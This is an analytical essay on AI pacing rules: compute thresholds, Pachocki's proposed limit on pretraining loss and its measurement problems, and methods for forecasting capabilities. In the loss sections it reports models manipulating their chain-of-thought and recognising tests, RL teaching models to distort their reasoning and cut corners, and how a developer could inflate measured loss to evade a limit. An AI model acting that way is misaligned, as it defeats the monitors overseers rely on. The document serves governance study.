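In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 2 × 10²⁵. On its own, the small model is well below the American threshold, though much of its ability came from the larger run. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, would count both runs, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

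New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Lawmakers later adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and that definition has no separate rule for distillation. Such a rule would be hard to apply when one company distils another's model, because the distilling company may not know how much compute the original took.

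Users can also get more ability out of a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from the 400-billion-parameter model above would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly one part in 45 million of its training compute. If a user applied a thousand times as much compute to one important problem, the total would still be only about one part in 45,000.

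Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving even when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. He expects this to make tests for dangerous abilities much harder. It also means that a regulator could know a model's training compute exactly and still not know what the model can do for someone with a large budget. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for a running system.

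### Moving the line, or adding to it

The usual reply is that governments can update the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心. In Europe, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, as Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

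One side wants the compute threshold to pick out the most advanced models, and the other wants it to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. No single number can do both for long. Picking out the most advanced models requires raising the threshold as the largest runs grow, or it will cover too many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. But the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

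Lowering the limit also makes it harder to enforce, and cheaper chips add to the problem. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²² FLOP in just over five years to keep the same ability out of reach. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of sixfold progress, they could match the result of that run in about 50 days, if the gains carried over to runs that small. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

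Compute is easier to use as a limit when it is combined with other triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and complement them with other metrics. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. A developer could similarly set a fairly low compute threshold that requires it to test the model at set checkpoints, with a separate rule for which results would stop the run. The threshold would then only have to be low enough to catch the dangerous runs, and a false alarm would lead to some extra testing instead of a cancelled model.

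## Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on training compute becomes looser whenever someone finds a more efficient training method. A limit on pretraining loss would instead restrict how well a model predicts text it has never seen, so a developer that learned to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still face the same limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss to agree on shared limits. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considered loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because it accounts for efficiency gains.

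### What loss measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss is a score for how much probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

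loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens the model predicted, and p₁ is the probability it gave to the first of them. Suppose it gave 20% to "really", 50% to "like" and 10% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.54 and the perplexity is about 4.6. This perplexity means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave 100% to the right token would have a loss of zero.

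A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store text in fewer bits when it can guess most of what comes next. At a loss of 0.91, a file of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,313 bits, and at 0.76 it takes about 1,096. Pachocki argues that the techniques used to build modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. If that is right, loss comes close to measuring that intelligence.

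*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. This gives some support for using loss to compare models' abilities. But the researchers kept the type of text, the model design and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) fixed, and these differ between competing companies.

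Loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two options. One is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a 70% probability, for an average loss of 0.53. The other is right 90% of the time but gives its choice a 99.9% probability, for an average loss of 0.69. The second model is more accurate but has the higher loss, because when it is wrong it has given the correct option a probability of only 0.1%. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that a more confident model will have lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Pretraining discourages overconfidence this extreme, so the problem is probably small for frontier models, but a small difference in loss between two models need not mean that the one with the lower loss is more capable.

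### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, it has measured loss on a set of internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki published the results for 13 models, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The table gives the main loss values that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports, with the perplexity and geometric average probability that each implies.

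| Loss | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", expected but not yet known |

The last row is an extrapolation. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects the usual checks on a model's behaviour to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests.

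He asks developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such a model, on how to evaluate it and how to attack its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough for its use. He also asks them to adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

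Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki had explained why he wants a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations. The method works because much of a model's ability comes from written reasoning, and OpenAI avoids training that reasoning to look good. But Pachocki reported that the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

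That last reason links loss to danger more directly than the general claim that smarter models are riskier. Writing out reasoning doesn't lower a model's pretraining loss, so loss reflects what the model can do without written reasoning, which a monitor that reads reasoning can't detect. As loss falls, the model can do more that such a monitor would miss. A limit on loss would restrict these hidden capabilities until someone builds a monitor that can detect them.

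The proposal leaves most of the rule open. Pachocki names a range in which he expects new abilities, but he doesn't say whether the first limit should be at the top of that range or well above it. He also doesn't say which other measurements would count or how anyone would decide that monitoring had reached its milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he names nobody to judge whether a company has complied. Pachocki had suggested in *An Alien Mind* that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards, so he doesn't seem to oppose outside enforcement. When critics raised problems with the details, three OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet.

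One advantage of loss as a warning signal is that it is available early. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, called it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can also measure loss at each checkpoint and stop training before it reaches the limit. Unlike a test of dangerous skills, this doesn't require getting a half-trained model to attempt a difficult task.

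### The same loss on two scales

Companies can't share a limit on pretraining loss unless they measure loss on the same scale, and they don't. Loss is an average per token, and each company splits text into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions for the same text, and each prediction is easier on average because it covers less text.

Suppose OpenAI's tokens averaged 4.5 bytes (a byte is about one character of English text or code) and a rival's averaged 3.5. These lengths are only illustrative. Now suppose both companies had equally good models and tested them on the same text, and OpenAI measured a loss of 0.70 per token. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give. Dividing by the length of the tokens gives the loss per byte, and from that we can work out what the rival would measure:

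0.70 / 4.5 ≈ 0.156 nats per byte

0.156 × 3.5 ≈ 0.54 nats per token

The two models predict the text equally well, but OpenAI's has a loss of 0.70 per token and the rival's has a loss of 0.54. If both companies had promised to stop at 0.70, the rival would have to stop far too early, when its model was only as good as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.90. That is about the level of GPT-4.

Manheim raised this problem on the day Pachocki published. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put its models significantly closer to any fixed limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since a limit in nats per byte would treat both companies alike. Manheim also objected that a company that wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why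 the first version is unfair to them.

Converting loss to a per-byte measure doesn't make companies' results comparable if they test on different text. Anthropic published its own loss curve with Kaplan's reply, and it falls over time, as OpenAI's does. But The Rupture Brief reports that each company measures loss on its own code, so the two curves can't be compared directly. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, and a model may do better on a codebase that resembles its training data.

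Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. It would have to stay out of everyone's training data, which is easiest if the text is new or secret. Until such a dataset exists, Don't Worry About the Vase argues, changes in loss between models from the same company matter most. Those changes are enough to hold a company to a limit it has set for itself, but they don't show a rival how close the company is to that limit on a scale the rival can compare with its own.

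### The sharp fall in 2026

OpenAI's figures also attracted attention because of how quickly they had started to fall. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

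The two rates give very different amounts of warning. At the earlier rate, loss would take about 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the later rate, it would take less than five months, then about seven more weeks to reach 0.68. Companies that needed half a year to negotiate a limit at 0.70 could pass it before agreeing on it.

Earlier progress was less even than a straight line suggests. The line falls by only about 0.07 over more than three years, less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had barely a better loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a great deal by GPT-6.2. Cotra and colleagues excluded an internal OpenAI model with an even lower loss from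 their fit.

The most worrying possible explanation is that AI has started to speed up the research, because better models would then help to produce the next fall in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But this forecast doesn't establish that AI caused the break in February 2026.

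OpenAI may also have delayed scaling up its pretraining runs and then caught up. Raschka recalls that the field had focused mostly on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. So OpenAI could have reached that loss much earlier by spending more, and part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a level it had reached before. If so, the fast rate might not last, since OpenAI would gain from catching up only once. This explanation also fits fairly well with Pachocki's view of progress in *An Alien Mind*, where he describes new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make along the way as they get access to more compute.

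Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two explanations. If the 2026 models' losses match what their compute predicts, the cause was scale, and if the losses are lower, the methods improved. The plot couldn't show whether people or AI systems found the better methods.

Alternatively, the break could be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. It also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for that. The new tokenizer packs text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, models from 2024 onwards would look worse than they were, and the early trend would look too flat. This could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but a tokenizer change in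 2024 can't explain a sudden fall in 2026.

Ord has also suggested that newer models score well because they trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested a version of this concern on open-weight models. He measured their loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the three sets of results correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that code is a special case. Results on individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly, though, and OpenAI's curve is based on one small dataset.

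These explanations could all be true, and outsiders can't yet say how much each contributed. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to plan for the faster rate when setting a limit. If the fall turns out to be a one-off, they will have prepared too early, but that is less harmful than learning too late that the faster rate has continued.

### Ability that loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's ability. For example, The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Lorica compares GPT-4o with the later o3, which has roughly the same loss but scores 149.

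On Epoch AI's version of such an index, the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year. If the two scales match, a gap of 22 points represents about 16 months of progress at the frontier. A limit on pretraining loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would get past such a limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He then fitted a simple equation that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from the loss of its base model, adjusted for tokenizers, and its release date:

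score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The estimate of c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Models with the same loss therefore improved about 52% as fast as the frontier, though the interval for that percentage is wide, from 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The previous section's estimate for a cap on compute was similar, a little under half of the yearly gain, although it came from different models and a different method.

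Ivanov doubts the figure will carry over exactly, especially if pretraining were capped. Companies would then put more of their researchers and chips into the later stages, which could make those stages improve faster than they did in his data. But those stages may need better base models to keep producing gains, in which case progress would slow by more than half. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

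Kaplan also worries that if the limit stops companies from lowering their loss, they will have a stronger reason to scale up reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's earlier essay helps explain the danger. A model's thoughts may look well aligned at first, but enough training on very hard goals can teach it to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

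The two scientists are worried about different kinds of ability. Abilities from pretraining are harder to monitor because they needn't show up in written reasoning. Abilities from reinforcement learning may be easier to see, at least while monitors still work, but the training also encourages the model to cut corners. Limiting only one kind of training would push companies towards the other. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for limits on both, though he hasn't said what those measurements would be.

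Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, asked whether OpenAI meant to allow all training after pretraining. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient. He would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules. Larsen and colleagues conclude, more mildly, that a gap in a limit is a reason to add to it later. Their one reservation is that a weak rule might satisfy people and prevent a better one, but they think a first real standard would more likely make the next one easier to adopt.

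### Progress that waits behind the limit

A company that has stopped at a limit can still look for better ways to train, and Lorica lists this among Anthropic's objections. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used. If everyone stopped for a year while research continued at the 2026 rate, the first company to restart could lower its loss by about 0.16 in a single run. That is about the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the first model that produced groundbreaking mathematics, and nobody would have had the intermediate models to learn from.

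The danger remains even if the company doesn't choose to restart. Stein-Perlman points out that someone could steal the accumulated methods (he mentions China in particular), and that this would probably end the pause suddenly. He therefore thinks it crucial to limit AI research itself. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies can use or, as a second choice, make them wait before they use a new model.

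Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. Companies that move chips away from research can move them back, and companies that delay using their models build up a stock of unused ones. They also argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the damage from the later sprint outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that a limit might be lifted gradually or stay in place. They would still prefer a version of Pachocki's proposal that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Compliance with that restriction would be far harder to check than pretraining loss, which can be measured on a fixed dataset.

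### Raising the loss on purpose

A limit on loss gives a company a reason to make its model look worse than it is, so people who check the limit have to watch for this unusual kind of cheating. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

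A company could do the same thing less crudely. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in the test are of a kind the model has learned to avoid, and that it gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens then contributes 20.7 to the total. If the loss on all the other tokens averages 0.70, the overall loss comes to:

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.90

A model in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities would score about the same as GPT-4. An auditor who looked at the loss on individual tokens would notice this trick at once. Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about changes with an innocent explanation. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at a time, switch to an odd tokenizer, or add data that happens to make predictions worse in a way that is hard to undo. Each change could have a good technical reason, so people might honestly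 disagree about whether the company was cheating.

Stein-Perlman thinks it is surely easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Manheim replied that loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, though he accepted that a company willing to sabotage its score on a particular dataset could do so trivially. So the limit would depend on the companies' good faith or on competent auditors. According to Larsen and colleagues, auditors would need to read the pretraining code and examine the data, and they might also briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. This takes much deeper access than counting chips.

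Kaplan's reply goes further than Pachocki's proposal on this point because it includes evaluators who work inside the companies. He would keep loss as one measure in a broader system that makes up for its weaknesses. His stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) without human oversight. Loss gives little direct evidence of this, because two companies could train models with the same loss even if AI did most of the research at only one of them. Lorica would therefore track AI's share of the work of building new models, and whether monitoring is improving, at least as closely as loss.

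### Where the line would go

Even an honest, comparable and complete measure of loss would not show which value is dangerous. Don't Worry About the Vase records Yudkowsky's remark, when OpenAI published its curve, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had the numbers for years and can now say that important mathematics arrived at a loss of about 0.76, but it could not have set a limit there beforehand for that reason. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear in the next range either.

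Pachocki says one weakness of his own proposal is that loss is detached from evaluations that a developer can act on. If a model helps a novice make a pathogen in a test, the developer knows what to fix, but they can't tell from a loss of 0.70 which safeguard to add.

He also notes that nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have because some of any text is unpredictable. The size of the next improvement depends on this floor. On OpenAI's code, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining removable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about 13% if it were 0.30. OpenAI's curve would look the same so far with either floor.

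Whether this matters depends on what the limit is for. Loss is a poor alarm for a specific danger because its threshold would be a guess. This is much less of a problem for Larsen and colleagues, who want to slow down now in any case and need only a limit that companies can see. For that purpose, the limit should be set at the loss the best models have already reached. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and judge it good, though less good than other ways of pacing.

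A limit of that kind also needs a condition for lifting it. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's milestone is meant to supply that evidence, but a new monitoring method would itself have to be tested on models more capable than those it was developed on. If developers agree on the numerical limit but leave the milestone vague, each can decide for itself that the milestone has been reached.

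## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

A developer planning a large training run can predict the finished model's pretraining loss quite well, but predicting its abilities takes a second step that is much less reliable.

### From compute to loss to test scores

The first step uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learns from. A widely used version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022):

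loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss floor. The developer trains a series of small models, finds the constants that best fit their losses, and enters the N and D of the planned run. If α and β were both 0.3, close to the published estimates, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term and ten times as much text would halve the third. Laws of this kind hold over many orders of magnitude, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

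The second step relates loss, or some other general measure of ability, to the score on a particular test. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ability + b))

The score stays near zero while models are weak, then climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. The constants a and b differ from test to test. To estimate them well, a forecaster needs scores from models already on the steep part. Ivanov's results showed that a curve based on loss also goes out of date as the later stages of training improve.

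### The dispute over sudden jumps

For a while, researchers disagreed about whether the second step was possible. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

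Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time answers correctly about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, that rises to about 11%, and at 95%, to about 60%. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

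Forecasters can therefore track the smooth quantity and calculate the all-or-nothing score from it. The finding is less reassuring about danger, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a cyberattack that gets nine out of ten steps right usually fails. The choice of score also doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues, whose work the previous section discussed, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even on a smooth score.

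A 2024 study by David Owen, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, found that compute predicts a model's combined score on a large collection of tasks but not its score on individual ones. The combined score rises smoothly because scores on different tasks jump at different amounts of compute.

### How well six methods did

Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six forecasting methods, predicting past results using only earlier data. Each method started from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two methods predicted a test score directly from that input. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, a single number that captures most of what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common.

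The researchers sorted 38 models by date into four groups, then fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square, in percentage points) for the best models of their time across six benchmarks.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
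| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 points is respectable, but some of the test periods were only two months long, so the back-test is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. The best method also started from a model's release date. That date is a proxy for everything that usually improves over time, so it gives no warning that a particular run will be unusual.

The team then forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents, using release dates and Elo ratings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% for agents with a simple setup and 87% for the best available. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert in machine-learning research, they predicted 0.73.

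The gap between 54% and 87% comes from elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public setup. That 29-point difference is more than three times the error of the best forecasting method. A developer that forecasts the result of its own modest tests may therefore badly underestimate what a determined user will get out of the model.

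Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench was somewhat high. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum user Aaron Staley put the best score at 75% in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and pointed out that the scenario *AI 2027* had the score reaching 85% by the end of that month. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was closer than the scenario's. They had worried that their method would forecast too low, because it didn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

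Their date ranges were much less useful for planning. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Two general measures of ability

Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks for long forecasts because models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

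expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the published scores together. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, after adjusting for things like lucky guesses. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. The 90% interval for that score is 159.3 to 165.8, so even the current level is uncertain by almost three months of progress in either direction.

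METR's time horizon uses a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It runs the AI agent on each task six times, then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

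A two-hour horizon does not mean, as people often assume, that an AI can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and the people METR timed were new to them.

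Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

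### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Earlier forecasts of the same quantity had been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought 8 hours by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 fell far short. Much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She already felt that her month-old forecasts were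 much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from February, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

The time horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. By May 2026 METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks, because *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. People have to spend days on each attempt at a longer task, and some fail. When nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate how long the task would take a person.

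Work that takes days also tends to involve judgement, which a program can't easily score. METR therefore added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had similarly found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up of recent years was mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train on them. A forecast for software may therefore not apply to skills that are hard to score.

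### An extrapolation and its range

Suppose a developer decides in November 2026 that it wants extra safeguards before anyone trains a model with a horizon of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. (The threshold is only an illustration.) Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models would reach it in:

3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9.2 months

Both inputs are uncertain. METR originally estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. If the new rate is uncertain in the same proportion, the doubling time lies between about 2.8 and 4.6 months. The starting point could be further off. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. If all those times were off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would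 be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

| True horizon in November 2026 | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 2.8 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 4.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 hours | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 27 hours | 7.2 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| 12 hours | 10.6 | 13.6 | 17.3 |

A developer that only needs to know when METR's measured figure will reach 160 hours can use the middle row, because an error in the human times would affect both the threshold and the starting point. The other rows matter if the threshold is meant to represent four weeks of real work.

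The table assumes that the trend continues, and trends in AI have broken before. According to Epoch AI, growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Models that don't reason at length gained only about 6 points a year. Extrapolating that rate from GPT-4o in May 2024 gives a score of about 141 for the best model of June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored over 21 points more. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the forecast would have been off by about four doublings. Another break may be under way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

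Some critics think extrapolations like this one exaggerate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although two of them led its index. These results are good evidence against reading a 160-hour horizon as a month of an employee's work. They are weaker evidence that the models are safe, because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, have a clear test of success and so are more like the benchmarks than like office work.

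### Average ability and the first appearance of a dangerous one

All these methods forecast models' average performance across many tasks. A developer deciding whether a run is too dangerous needs to know when a model will first be able to do a specific task, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A good forecast of average performance may not help much with that.

Forecasting an ability is difficult partly because a test gives almost no information before the ability appears. On a test with a slope of 0.3 on Epoch AI's scale, a model 20 points below the test's difficulty would score about 0.2%, one 10 points below would score 5%, and one at the same level would score 50%. If models improve by 14 points a year, the rise from 5% to 50% takes less than nine months. The test therefore gives nearly the same result when the ability is two years away as when it is four years away.

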